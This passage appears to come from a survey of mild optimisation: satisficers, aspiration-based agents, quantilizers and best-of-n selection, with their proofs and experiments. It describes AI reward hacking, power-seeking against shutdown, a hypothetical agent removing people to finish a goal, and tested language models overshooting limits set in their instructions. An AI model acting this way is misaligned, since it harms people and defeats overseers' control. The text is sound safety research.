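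*Mild optimization* describes this as a lack of *reflective stability*. A satisficer approves of its own way of making decisions, but also of others, including maximising. This matters even if it never rewrites itself, because at many points in its reasoning, taking the top-ranked option is just as easy as taking a random good one. The entry concludes that a satisficer's mildness is assured only if all its thinking runs on fixed, known procedures that never maximise, and if it sets up no computations more complicated than a pocket calculator's. An agent that writes and runs software does not meet that condition.

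### Aiming for a range

The maximum always satisfies a goal of "at least this much". Since 2023, Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research has led SatisfIA, a project to design agents that have no quantity to maximise. The user instead specifies a set of acceptable expected outcomes, which the project calls an aspiration. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) present the project's most general algorithm in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*. The algorithm can handle several measures at once and does not assume that more of a measure is better. For example, a user can ask for ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, at no more than one euro each.

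The agent needs a model that predicts the probability of each result of each action. It works backwards from the end of the task to calculate which expected totals it could still reach after each action. It then chooses an action, or a random mixture of actions, that fits the target, and sets a new target for the situation that follows.

Suppose a clinic asks an agent to buy masks so that the expected total is between 40 and 50 boxes. The agent chooses a supplier, then an order size.

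| Supplier | Chance of having stock | Possible orders | Expected totals within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop | 100% | 20 or 60 boxes | 20 to 60 |
| Wholesaler | 50% | 40 or 200 boxes | 20 to 100 |

A maximiser would order 200 boxes from the wholesaler if it could, for an expected total of 100. A satisficer told to get at least 40 might do the same. The agent with a target range cannot, because 100 is above its range.

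The agent could still use either supplier, since it can reach 40 to 50 with both. At the shop, its target for the second step remains 40 to 50. If it places the large order with probability p, the expected total is 20 + 40p, so any p from 0.5 to 0.75 meets the target.

At the wholesaler, the agent might get nothing. The midpoint of its target, 45, lies 31.25% of the way from 20 to 100, and the agent keeps that relative position in each situation it reaches. If the wholesaler has no stock, the only possible target is 0. If there is stock, the new midpoint is 40 + 0.3125 × 160 = 90, and the agent aims for 85 to 95. Averaged over both cases, the expected total is between 42.5 and 47.5, within the original range.

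The agent uses explicit safety criteria to choose between suppliers, one of which is to prefer less variable results. If the agent aims for 45 boxes, the standard deviation is about 19 boxes at the shop and 69 at the wholesaler, so this criterion favours the shop.

A more unusual criterion is *disordering potential*, which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried to, or if it malfunctioned. For an agent with k possible actions, each certain to lead to a different final state, the value is ln k. This rises from about 0.7 for two actions to 6.9 for a thousand, so the criterion discourages an agent from entering situations where it could do many different things. Another option is to penalise KL divergence from a default policy, such as one learned by watching people do similar tasks.

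Dima and colleagues advise against minimising any of these criteria outright, because that would bring back the problem of optimising an imperfect measure. Their agent can instead choose actions at random, favouring those that score better on safety.

Heitzig and his collaborators prove that the expected total will fall within the target if the agent's model of the world is correct and the target is reachable. But this guarantees only the average. In the example, the shop sells only 20 or 60 boxes at a time, so the clinic will never receive between 40 and 50. They also give a more alarming case. An agent told to return the global temperature to its pre-industrial level could get the average right by choosing at random, with the right odds, between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect. The criteria for variance and safety are meant to steer the agent away from such plans,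 which means much of the safety depends on them.

A target range weakens an agent's incentive to build a maximiser of the same quantity, because the maximiser would overshoot the range. The agent might still build a system that maximises the probability of landing in the range. In 2024 the project set aside the question of how to stop an agent from causing others to maximise.

The project also assumes that programmers write the decision rule by hand and keep it separate from whatever the agent learns. That excludes agents whose decisions come from a single large neural network, such as a language model. The proof therefore does not cover a language model that merely receives a target range in its instructions.

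### Limited goals and power

A limited goal can still bring an agent into conflict with people. An agent whose goal was to make only a few trillion paperclips might expect people to shut it down if they discovered this, and might conclude that getting rid of them was the surest way to finish.

Heitzig agrees that conflicting goals are a serious problem, and regards his approach as a possibly necessary part of AI safety, not a complete plan. He thinks a system should refuse tasks that are likely to interfere with other people's goals, and that a human jury might have to approve the plans of the most powerful systems. He would also have users set the desired probability of success well below 100%, so that the agent has no reason to eliminate every risk of failure. The lower target helps if the agent would otherwise attack people only to gain a little extra certainty, but he still needs the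 refusals for tasks that are themselves harmful.

Alexander Turner raised a more general objection by extending his work on power-seeking to agents that do not maximise, including satisficers and quantilizers. In a simplified case, a task can end in four ways, with the agent switched off in one and still running in the other three. The goal makes some of these endings acceptable, and the agent picks one of the acceptable endings at random. Whether one, two or three endings are acceptable, the agent stays on 75% of the time, averaged over all the ways of deciding which ones are acceptable. A maximiser also stays on 75% of the time if each of the four endings is equally likely to rank highest. Both agents tend to stay on because most of the endings involve staying on, and lowering an agent's standards does not change that.

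Heitzig replies that this is a counting argument and seems to assume the agent chooses at random. His agents would instead choose using safety criteria, including measures of their own power. In the simplified case, we can suppose the agent prefers to be switched off whenever that is acceptable.

| Acceptable endings | Stays on, choosing at random | Stays on, preferring to be switched off |
|---|---|---|
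| 1 of 4 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 of 4 | 75% | 50% |
| 3 of 4 | 75% | 25% |

His reply is correct but incomplete. A safety criterion can reverse the tendency, but only if the goal leaves the agent more than one acceptable ending. A very demanding target could therefore lead to power-seeking even in an agent with good safety criteria. The criteria also need a workable measure of power. Heitzig calls this a key challenge, since an agent in a complicated environment may have far too many reachable states to count.

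Turner's argument relies on an average over every possible assignment of goals, so it does not show what an agent will do with the goals that people actually give it.

### Language models with a target level

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether ordinary language models keep to a limited goal stated in their instructions. The tests used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, both small models from 2024, and each test ran ten times per model, with 100 steps per run. At every step the model received the rules, the full history and a separate score for each objective, and replied with one or two numbers.

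In one test, two models each had to keep a level close to a target while random disturbances pushed it up and down. A model earned one point for each unit it added, but whenever the level was more than ten units from the target, it lost ten points for each unit of difference. Both models largely succeeded. When they had two independent levels to manage, however, both tended to push one of them far above its target.

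GPT-4o mini gave the most extreme results. In one run it did well for 41 steps, then let the second level climb, ending 227 units above its target of 100. In another it kept increasing the amount it added, mostly by five units at a time, until it was adding 325 units in one step and the level was almost 11,000 above the target. It gained 325 points for that step and lost more than 100,000.

In another test, the model divided up to ten units per step between two stocks, and each extra unit in a stock was worth less than the one before. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku split the units at first, but from step 11 it put all ten into the same stock. The stocks finished at 1,076 and 154. An even split of 615 each would have earned about 337 points from the harvest instead of 254, and would have avoided an imbalance penalty that had reached 460 points per step by the end. A hint about balance in the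 instructions improved the results, but some runs still failed.

The failures were milder in a final test, which involved harvesting a resource that regrows. Claude 3.5 Haiku took somewhat too much, while GPT-4o mini took too little and often fell into pointless cycles.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose do not report failure rates. They found that some runs succeeded throughout and many went well for tens of steps before failing. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, add that models usually did not recover once they had gone wrong. They prefer individual logs to averages because failures start at different steps and can favour either objective, so averaging hides them. That is a good reason not to average the levels, but they could still have counted the failed runs. Without a count, it is hard to tell how common the failures were.

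An agent that was maximising its score would have stopped, because running away lost points, so this behaviour differs from that of the runaway optimiser the researchers compare it to. The regular increases of five look more like a model continuing a number pattern from its own history, which is the first explanation Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer. That explanation does not account for why the same models could manage one target but not two. They also suggest that training may add up different rewards in a way that lets a model do well enough by pursuing one and neglecting the rest. Whatever the cause, the models exceeded a clear limit in their instructions, which is a problem for any developer who relies on instructions alone to keep an agent mild.

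These results come from two small models that are about two years old, so they are weak evidence about how often current models fail. *SimulCost* (2026) found related problems when it tested language models on tuning physics simulations. Experts who read the logs found cases in which a model reached an acceptable result early but kept searching for the best one, although its instructions said that every attempt added to the cost. In other cases, models stopped too soon and missed more efficient solutions. This looks more like poor judgement about when to stop than a constant pull towards maximising.

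*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes two ways a long-running agent can drift from its goal. In *commitment drift*, the goal is missing from what the model reads at later steps. In *binding drift*, the goal is still there, but the model no longer connects it to the object it concerns. The failures in BioBlue seem closer to binding drift, since the rules were in every prompt. If so, repeating the goal to the model may not be enough to prevent them.

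Who sets the target may also matter. Pihlakas and colleagues cite slot-machine experiments by Seungpil Lee and colleagues, in which language models went bankrupt considerably more often when they could choose their own target amounts and bet sizes.

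## Quantilizers: choosing at random among the better options

Jessica Taylor, first author of the MIRI agenda that posed mild optimisation as an open problem, presented a design for a mild optimiser, the *quantilizer*, at a workshop in 2016. It ranks its options by the proxy, as a maximiser does, but then picks at random among the best ones. Unlike a satisficer, which may take any plan that passes its threshold, however strange, a quantilizer seldom takes a plan that was very unlikely to begin with. Taylor proved a limit on how often it does.

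### The rule

A q-quantilizer needs a base distribution over actions, a proxy, and a fraction q between 0 and 1. It then works as follows.

1. Rank the actions by expected proxy score.
2. Go down the ranking from the top, adding up the actions' base probabilities, until the total reaches q. If the last action would take the total past q, count only the part of its probability that fits.
3. Discard everything else, divide the remaining probabilities by q so that they add up to 1, and draw one action.

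With q = 1, the agent imitates the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it turns into a maximiser that can choose only actions the base distribution might produce.

Nobody can list every output of a language model, but a developer can approximate the rule by sampling. Drawing 1,000 outputs and picking one at random from the 10 with the highest scores is roughly a quantilizer with q = 0.01. (Best-of-n, which always keeps the top one, is a close practical relative.)

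The earlier example with three outputs shows the effect of q. Output A is good, B is mediocre, and C is the rare hack with the best proxy score but the worst quality.

| q | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C | Expected proxy score | Expected true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 96% | 0% | 4% | 0.621 | 0.88 |
| 0.25 | 92% | 0% | 8% | 0.622 | 0.86 |
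| 0.1 | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0.624 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 60% | 0% | 40% | 0.628 | 0.70 |
| 0.02 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.640 | 0.40 |

Discarding the worse half of the distribution removes B almost for free. After that, each halving of q doubles the chance of C.

### The bound on hidden cost

C becomes more common as q falls, but never more than 1/q times as common as it was in the base distribution. If p(a) is the base probability of an action a and Q(a) is its probability under the quantilizer, then Q(a) equals p(a)/q for an action the quantilizer keeps in full, less than that for one it keeps in part, and zero for one it discards. So Q(a) ≤ p(a)/q for every action.

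Now let c(a) be the hidden cost of an action, meaning any harm that the proxy leaves out. Nobody needs to know what this cost is, but it must never be negative. Then

expected cost under the quantilizer = Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ Σ (p(a)/q) × c(a) = (1/q) × expected cost under the base distribution.

Suppose that one action in a million causes a disaster that does 1,000 units of harm, and the rest are harmless. The expected harm from a single draw from the base distribution is 0.001 units. With q = 0.01, the chance of disaster is at most 1 in 10,000 and the expected harm is at most 0.1 units. If the disastrous action has the highest proxy score, a maximiser takes it every time and does 1,000 units of harm.

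The quantilizer's expected harm reaches 0.1 only if the disastrous action is in the top 1% by proxy score. If hidden harm is unrelated to the proxy score, the expected harm stays at 0.001.

MIRI's *New paper*, a summary of Taylor's work, gives the example of an agent that could reduce cancer rates by making some other fatal illness more common. Few people working on cancer would do this, so a base distribution modelled on them gives the plan a tiny probability, which the quantilizer can raise by at most a known factor. The same limit applies to handing the task to a maximiser, provided that people rarely do that either.

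This guarantee requires a weaker assumption than the earlier one, under which hard optimisation is safe if the proxy is nearly accurate for every available policy. A quantilizer only needs the proxy to be nearly accurate on average over the base distribution. Demski and Garrabrant explain that a designer could set q by dividing the proxy's average error by the expected error the designer will accept. If the average error is 0.001 and the designer will accept 0.05, q should be 0.02.

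Sampling is better suited to estimating an average, but disasters can be rare, like the hacks discussed earlier. A tester could easily see none in 1,000 samples and estimate the base cost as zero.

### Why the choice has to be random

Taylor also proved that the q-quantilizer has the highest expected proxy score of any rule for choosing actions that keeps the expected hidden cost within 1/q times the base cost, whatever the hidden cost turns out to be.

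To prove this, suppose a rule makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution. If all the hidden cost fell on that action, the expected cost would exceed the limit. So no permitted rule can give any action a probability above p(a)/q. A quantilizer gets the highest score under that restriction by giving the top-ranked actions their maximum probability until none is left for the rest.

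The theorem assumes that the hidden cost may fall wherever it does the most damage, as if an opponent had studied the selection rule and then chosen which actions to make harmful. Real costs have no such opponent, but a search that favours overrated actions can produce much the same result, so this adversarial assumption is more reasonable than it sounds.

The assumption also explains some odd features of the design. A contributor to the 2023 forum discussion *Why don’t quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* asked why the agent does not sample from between the 90th and 99th percentiles, or just take the action at the 99th. If a million actions are equally likely to begin with, always taking one of them makes it a million times as likely, and that action might account for all of the harm. Skipping the top 1% lowers the expected score without helping in the worst case,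 because the harmful actions might be just below the cutoff.

Other rules can do better if the designer knows more. In the three-output example, discarding the top 2% would remove C, but only a designer who knew how rare the hack was could choose that figure. One commenter in the discussion points out that a designer who knows how the proxy's error is distributed can calculate the best percentile, and the agent should then take the action at that percentile every time. However, small mistakes about the distribution can sometimes change the answer considerably.

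### When the guarantee holds

The bound requires a hidden cost that is never negative, so the proxy may overrate an action but not underrate it. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, analysed the case without that condition. He treats the designer's true reward as the sum of a stated part, the proxy, and an unstated part. Human demonstrations serve as the base distribution, and he assumes that the unstated part averages at least −k over them. The idea is that a teacher may leave something out of the instructions but will mostly get it right when demonstrating the task.

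The strategy with the best guarantee then depends on how good or bad the unstated part can be for a single action.

| Limit on the unstated part | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Never above c | Quantilizer | Its expected proxy score, minus k/q, minus c × (1 − q)/q |
| Never below −c | Maximiser or plain imitation, whichever guarantees more | Highest proxy score minus c, or the demonstrations' average proxy score minus k |
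| None | Plain imitation | The demonstrations' average proxy score minus k |

Taylor's result is the first row with c = 0. In the second row, a maximiser can lose at most c from whatever the designer left unstated, so if c is small the system may as well maximise. In the third row, the quantilizer has no guarantee.

A quantilizer can do much worse than imitation when some actions have large unstated benefits. Suppose half of the demonstrated actions bring an unstated benefit of 1,000 and the other half an unstated harm of 1,000. Imitation breaks even on average. But if the harmful half scores slightly higher on the proxy, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 picks only harmful actions and loses 1,000 every time. MIRI also notes that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected value. That could be true of many open-ended tasks, where everyday decisions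 may have large good and bad long-run effects that roughly cancel out. The guarantee is more convincing for a narrow task, where an action can do serious harm but can't bring a large benefit that the proxy misses.

### Carey's experiments

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a proxy that invites reward hacking.

| Task | Human demonstrations | Proxy | True goal | What the maximiser did |
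|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car: a car between two hills | 901 | How far right the car is | Reach the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish |
| Hopper: a simulated hopping robot | 3,835 | Average forward lean at the ankle | Stay up and travel forwards | Leaned forwards and fell over |
| Video Pinball: an Atari game | 380 | Score in the game | Score well without trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely |

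To build each quantilizer, he ranked the demonstrations by proxy score, kept the top fraction q, and trained a neural network to copy those demonstrations. The values of q ranged from 0.5 to 0.01. He compared the quantilizers with a network trained on all of the demonstrations and with a reinforcement learning agent trained to maximise the proxy.

The quantilizers beat the maximisers on the true goal in all three tasks, but only the Hopper quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat plain imitation. The Hopper quantilizers with larger q barely improved on imitation, and the quantilizers in Mountain Car and Video Pinball did somewhat worse than imitation.

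Beating the maximiser was easy in these tasks, because maximising the proxy goes wrong in them, and in Mountain Car and Video Pinball plain imitation beat the maximiser by more than the quantilizer did. Comparing the quantilizer with imitation is more informative, since a quantilizer is useful only if it does better than its base distribution.

Carey's experiment provides little evidence about whether the theorem is useful in Video Pinball, although that should have been the best case. It is the only one of the three tasks in which the unstated part has an upper limit, since trapping the ball can only lose points. But the theorem covers a perfect quantilizer, while Carey's networks saw a limited sample of demonstrations and copied them imperfectly. The top 1% is about 38 demonstrations in Hopper, 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball. In Video Pinball, a smaller q didn't consistently raise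 even the proxy score, so the networks had probably not learned to imitate the better games. Hopper had the most data, and its proxy was a reasonable guide to how well humans did, because people whose robots leaned further forwards also tended to do better.

### Finding a base distribution that is safe and useful

The guarantees all depend on the base distribution, and Demski and Garrabrant ask where a trusted one would come from. The obvious candidate today is a language model trained on human writing and prompted with a description of a capable, well-meaning person attempting the task. Such a model can produce good plans, but human writing also contains fraud, bad advice and stories about machines that turn on their makers. Even with that prompt, the model might imitate someone who only claims to be well-meaning.

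The difficulty grows as tasks get harder. To get work beyond what most experts could do, a developer has to ask the model to portray a rarer kind of person, use a smaller q, or both. Some of the model's most impressive outputs may then come from its portrayal of a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant biologist.

The base distribution also has to come from something other than the system it is meant to limit. An agent that wrote its own list of options could include thousands of trivial variations on one dangerous plan, and a random draw would probably select one.

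Some arithmetic shows when a base distribution is good enough. Say that a fraction s of attempts drawn from it succeed and a fraction h do serious harm while appearing to succeed. For nearly every selected attempt to look like a success, q must be about s, and the chance of harm can then be as high as h/s. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds and one in a million does harm, that is at most 1 in 1,000. If only one attempt in a million succeeds, the bound allows harm every time. (It also limits how much likelier a rare good solution can become.)

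Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes quantilizers and satisficers as relying on the intuition that a system needs more optimisation pressure to discover reward hacking than to discover the desired behaviour. In these terms, h has to be much smaller than s. This is plausible for routine work, which people often do well and seldom do disastrously, but doubtful for the most ambitious tasks. One participant in the 2023 discussion thought quantilizing would be fine for stacking blocks but not for curing cancer, because a cure requires the AI to do something unlikely and quantilizing restricts it to likely actions.

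Defenders can reply that a quantilizer only has to be safer than a stronger optimiser with the same proxy, and that a mediocre base distribution may be enough for that. But developers would still not know how safe the system is. *MONA* (2025), a paper on a different way of preventing reward hacking, lists quantilization among the alternatives and says its main shortcoming is that it is difficult to assess what counts as "good enough".

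### Choosing afresh at every step

An agent normally acts many times, and if it quantilizes each action separately, the bound weakens very quickly. Each choice can make an action up to 1/q times as likely, so a sequence of T choices can become up to (1/q)^T times as likely. With q = 0.1 and five choices, that is a factor of 100,000.

Suppose the agent has ten equally likely actions at each step, and one sequence of five actions leads to disaster. The base distribution produces this sequence once in 100,000 attempts. If each action in the sequence has the highest score at its step, quantilizing at each step produces the sequence every time. Quantilizing once, over complete five-step plans, would produce it at most once in 10,000 attempts.

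Taylor gives a more extreme example, in which a trading program decides every minute whether to buy or sell one share. The base distribution gives each option a probability of one half. Unknown to the program's designers, another computer records the decisions as ones and zeros and, after a million of them, runs the result as a program. No single decision is more than twice as likely as it was under the base distribution, but together the decisions could form the code of a dangerous AI. Quantilizing each trade separately would not write such a program, but the example shows that a limit on each decision does not by itself limit the whole sequence.

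If the decisions are unrelated and the total cost is the sum of their separate costs, there is no compounding, and the expected total stays within 1/q times the base cost however many decisions there are. The danger comes from actions that are harmless individually but harmful in combination.

Quantilizing over complete plans avoids the compounding but lowers the average score. For example, suppose an agent picks two numbers between 0 and 1, its score is their sum, and the base distribution is uniform over both. With q = 1/8, quantilizing each number separately gives an average score of 1.875, but can make a pair of numbers 64 times as likely as under the base distribution. Quantilizing over pairs gives an average of about 1.67, and makes a pair at most 8 times as likely.

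For long tasks there are far too many plans to rank. Vanessa Kosoy showed in 2018 that for some problems an agent can get a similar guarantee without ranking them. Her version, *quantilal control*, assumes a finite number of situations, or states, and known probabilities of moving between them. The proxy reward and the hidden penalty both depend on the current state and add up over time. The agent then looks for the policy that maximises

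expected proxy reward − η × the largest value, over all states, of (how often the policy visits the state ÷ how often the base policy visits it),

where η is the most that the hidden penalty could average under the base policy. A state that people almost never enter is therefore expensive to enter often, whichever series of steps leads there.

Kosoy proved that the best such policy can depend on the current state alone if the agent discounts future rewards at a constant rate, and that a computer can find it in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. In that sense, quantilizing isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation. But the state must include everything the hidden penalty depends on. For the trading program, this would include the record of all its past trades, which could take 2^1,000,000 different forms, so the method would not be efficient there.

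### Is a quantilizer a maximiser with little to say?

One critic argued in 2021 that a quantilizer is practically equivalent to a maximiser that can use only short strategies. If a long list of strategies is drawn at random from the base distribution, about a fraction q of them will rank in the top q, so the first should turn up within a few times 1/q entries. A maximiser could specify that strategy by its position in the list, which takes only about log₂(1/q) bits, or 7 bits for q = 0.01 and 20 bits for q = one in a million. With that many bits, plus a fixed number to describe how to generate the list, the maximiser can score as well as the quantilizer.

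The critic also argued the converse. If the base distribution favours short strategies, giving each n-bit strategy a probability of about 2^−n, then a quantilizer with q of about 2^−n will score as well as the best n-bit strategy. MIRI's researchers had already considered making AI systems safe by restricting their output and were generally dissatisfied with the idea, so the critic counted quantilizers as a failure.

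The equivalence concerns scores, and two agents with equal scores can do very different amounts of harm. A maximiser may use its 20 bits for anything, including a short command that starts a dangerous program. A quantilizer based on human behaviour takes that action at most about 1/q times as often as people do. The converse also fails for this base distribution, because people do not choose their actions by how briefly a computer could encode them. But the criticism is a good reason not to use the set of all possible computer programs as the base, since a very short program can launch an enormous search.

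### Setting q

Demski and Garrabrant's strongest practical objection is that q can be adjusted. Lowering it seems to improve performance while the risk rises, until the system fails, possibly suddenly. The three-output table shows this pattern, with the best proxy score at q = 0.02, where the model returns only the hack. A company competing with others would be constantly tempted to try a slightly smaller q.

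In 2023 Jeremy Gillen proposed calculating how strongly an AI should optimise from what the designer knows about the proxy's error. People would judge a sample of ordinary cases, and the designer would test the proxy on some judged cases that weren't used to build it. This gives an upper limit on the proxy's average error in ordinary conditions. Choosing at random from the top fraction q of options can multiply that error by up to 1/q, so the designer can calculate, for each q, a guaranteed minimum for the average true value the agent achieves, even if the errors fall in the worst possible places. The designer then picks the q with the highest minimum.

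A simple case shows how the calculation works. Let true values lie between 0 and 1, let proxy scores under the base distribution be evenly spread over the same range, and let the proxy overrate actions by at most k on average. The top fraction q has an average score of 1 − q/2, so the guaranteed value is

1 − q/2 − k/q,

which is highest at q = √(2k).

| Average overrating k | Best q | Guaranteed value at best q | Guaranteed value at q = 0.01 |
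|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.80 | None |
| 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.495 |
| 0.0002 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.975 |
| 0.00005 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

A proxy has to become a hundred times more accurate to justify a q ten times smaller. Confirming its accuracy also takes a lot of checking. If people examined 1,000 ordinary cases and found no errors, they could be 95% confident only that serious errors occur in fewer than about 3 cases per 1,000. Setting k to 0.003 gives a q of about 0.08. A million cases without errors would justify a q of about 0.002.

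Gillen's own version uses a probability distribution over possible true goals instead of a single proxy score. The best rule is then often a quantilizer, but it sometimes also excludes the highest-scoring actions because their estimates are too uncertain to rely on.

This approach replaces a guess with a calculation, and it makes the system more cautious where its designers know less. However, the scale from 0 to 1 treats the worst disaster as a loss of only one unit. If a disaster is a million times worse than an ordinary failure, the whole difference between ordinary success and failure takes up a millionth of the scale, and k would have to be tiny for the guarantee to be useful. Gillen also concedes that people will still be tempted to bypass the limits his version places on what a system can do.

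Newer papers have tended to cite quantilizers without building them. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), for example, names them as a design that can be capable without necessarily over-optimising. LessWrong's *Quantilization*, a reference entry last edited in December 2024, describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a design anyone could practically build. That description is fair for the trusted base distribution, but it seems too strong for the selection step, which takes a few lines of code once a developer has a model to sample from and a score to rank the samples.

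*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest recent work to Gillen's idea. The method starts with a policy known to be safe and a new one that has been optimised but not tested. The user states how much risk is acceptable, and data from the safe policy then determine how far the agent may depart from it. The risk guarantee holds for a finite amount of data and does not require the user to have chosen the right kind of model. In experiments ranging from answering questions to designing biological molecules, Prinster and colleagues found that the method could keep exploration safe from the first moment of deployment and could also improve performance. The method applies to losses with a known upper limit, and calibration requires a way to measure them, so it does not cover harm that nobody has thought to measure, which Taylor's bound was designed for.

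## Best-of-n selection: capping the number of candidates

Best-of-n generates n outputs and returns the one with the highest score. Changing n is the simplest way to adjust how hard a deployed system optimises. Because n is a whole number set in the software around the model, anyone running the system can read it, and lowering it requires no retraining.

### What a cap on n guarantees

Best-of-n can return an output only if at least one of the n draws produces it. If a single draw produces it with probability p, n draws produce it at least once with probability at most n × p. So whatever the proxy rewards, no output becomes more than n times as likely as in a single draw, and the expected harm the proxy doesn't measure is at most n times that of a single draw. A quantilizer with q = 1/n has the same limit.

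The distance moved follows from a short calculation. Give each output a percentile u between 0 and 1 according to its proxy score, so that a single draw is equally likely to land anywhere. The highest of n draws then has probability density n × u^(n−1), and the average of ln u under that density is −1/n. Therefore

KL = ln n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

This formula is exact when each output has a negligible probability. In other cases it gives an upper limit, according to a proof by Ahmad Beirami and colleagues that Wahi cites. In the three-output example, best-of-4 moved the model 0.47 nats, against a limit of 0.64.

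| n | Most that any output's probability can grow | Largest KL divergence | Average percentile of the returned output | Chance of returning a top-scoring hack that is 1 output in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 times | 0.64 nats | 80 | 0.04% |
| 64 | 64 times | 3.17 nats | 98.5 | 0.6% |
| 1,024 | 1,024 times | 5.93 nats | 99.9 | 9.7% |

Raising n from 64 to 1,024 less than doubles the KL divergence but makes the hack about 15 times as likely. For rare outputs, n is therefore more informative than the KL divergence.

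Both limits assume that the candidates are drawn independently from one model. If a system rewrites its candidates after seeing their scores, the later candidates no longer come from the base distribution, so the limits do not apply.

### Gold and proxy reward models

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports the founding experiment on how far selection can go before it does harm. Measuring small changes in quality repeatedly would have taken too many human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a reward model in place of people. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and they treated its scores as the true goal. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked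 the gold score. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gold model is usually made much larger than the proxy to imitate the fact that human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture in full.

With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × ln d).

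Here α describes how quickly optimisation helps at first, and β describes how quickly the benefit wears off. Gao and his co-authors chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000. It then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. If the peak came at 4 nats (n of about 150) and the formula held that far, the gain would not disappear until 16 nats (n of about 24 million). The curve is so flat near its peak that choosing n = 75 or n = 300 instead would lose less than 1% of the gain. The exact choice of n therefore matters little for average quality, but doubling n can double the frequency of rare failures.

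Larger proxy reward models gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. Under best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, while under reinforcement learning only β needed to change. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing, whatever their size. A larger language model gained less from optimisation because it performed better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

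Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement or do the same damage. Best-of-n searches close to the starting model, while each step of reinforcement learning builds on the one before. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the two were much more similar, though reinforcement learning had a somewhat higher peak gold score.

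They also tried a KL penalty, which subtracts from the reward an amount proportional to the distance moved. With the penalty, the model reached a higher proxy score at any given distance, but its gold score at that distance was no better. The penalty worked like stopping the training early. They warned that this result might depend heavily on their training settings. (In theory, KL penalties can also fail when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed.)

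The experiment could not detect any difference between the gold model's preferences and what people want. Its models were also too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and Gao and his co-authors expected that the curves might not hold for models that could. Today's models are far more capable, so the general pattern is better supported than the exact formulas.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design on a larger scale. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then tested them with up to 8,192 candidates for each of 128 new prompts. The best gold score a proxy could reach grew with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. This formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation with noise-free labels, and about 95%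 to 96% when noise had changed a third of the labels.

They also proved a limit for a simplified model in which true quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If p is the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt, then

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(KL, ln(1 + 2pM))).

Beyond a certain distance, further optimisation cannot raise the limit without more preference data. Aouad and his co-authors recommend a KL divergence of about ln(pM), which implies that n should grow at most in proportion to the amount of data. But nobody knows p for a real system. In their experiments, they used the gold scores to find the best n for each proxy, so the results support the formula for the height of the peak but don't show that the rule would find the peak.

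### When quality turns, and tuning n

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways true quality can respond as selection gets stronger. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Which of these happens depends on how true quality varies with an output's percentile on the proxy. If outputs around the 90th percentile are the best, quality rises and then falls.

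They state a theorem that quality has at most one turning point as n increases, for any true goal with bounded, non-negative values, but this is too broad. Suppose the good answers are those between the 50th and 95th percentiles of the proxy score, together with the top 0.01%, and all others are worthless. Best-of-n then returns a good answer 75% of the time at n = 4, 2% at n = 100 and 63% at n = 10,000, so quality falls and then rises again, giving two turning points. The conclusion holds if true quality changes direction at most once as the proxy percentile rises. A developer would have to check this condition before relying on the theorem.

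HedgeTune, a method for choosing n, needs a set of responses with both proxy scores and true scores. It converts the proxy scores to percentiles and weights each response by how likely best-of-n is to return it. It then looks for the n at which the weighted average true score stops rising. The developer does this once, before deployment, and can take the true scores from a better reward model that is too slow for everyday use.

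HedgeTune can also tune soft best-of-n, a gentler procedure that draws n candidates and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(λ × score). With λ = 0, every candidate is equally likely, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n.

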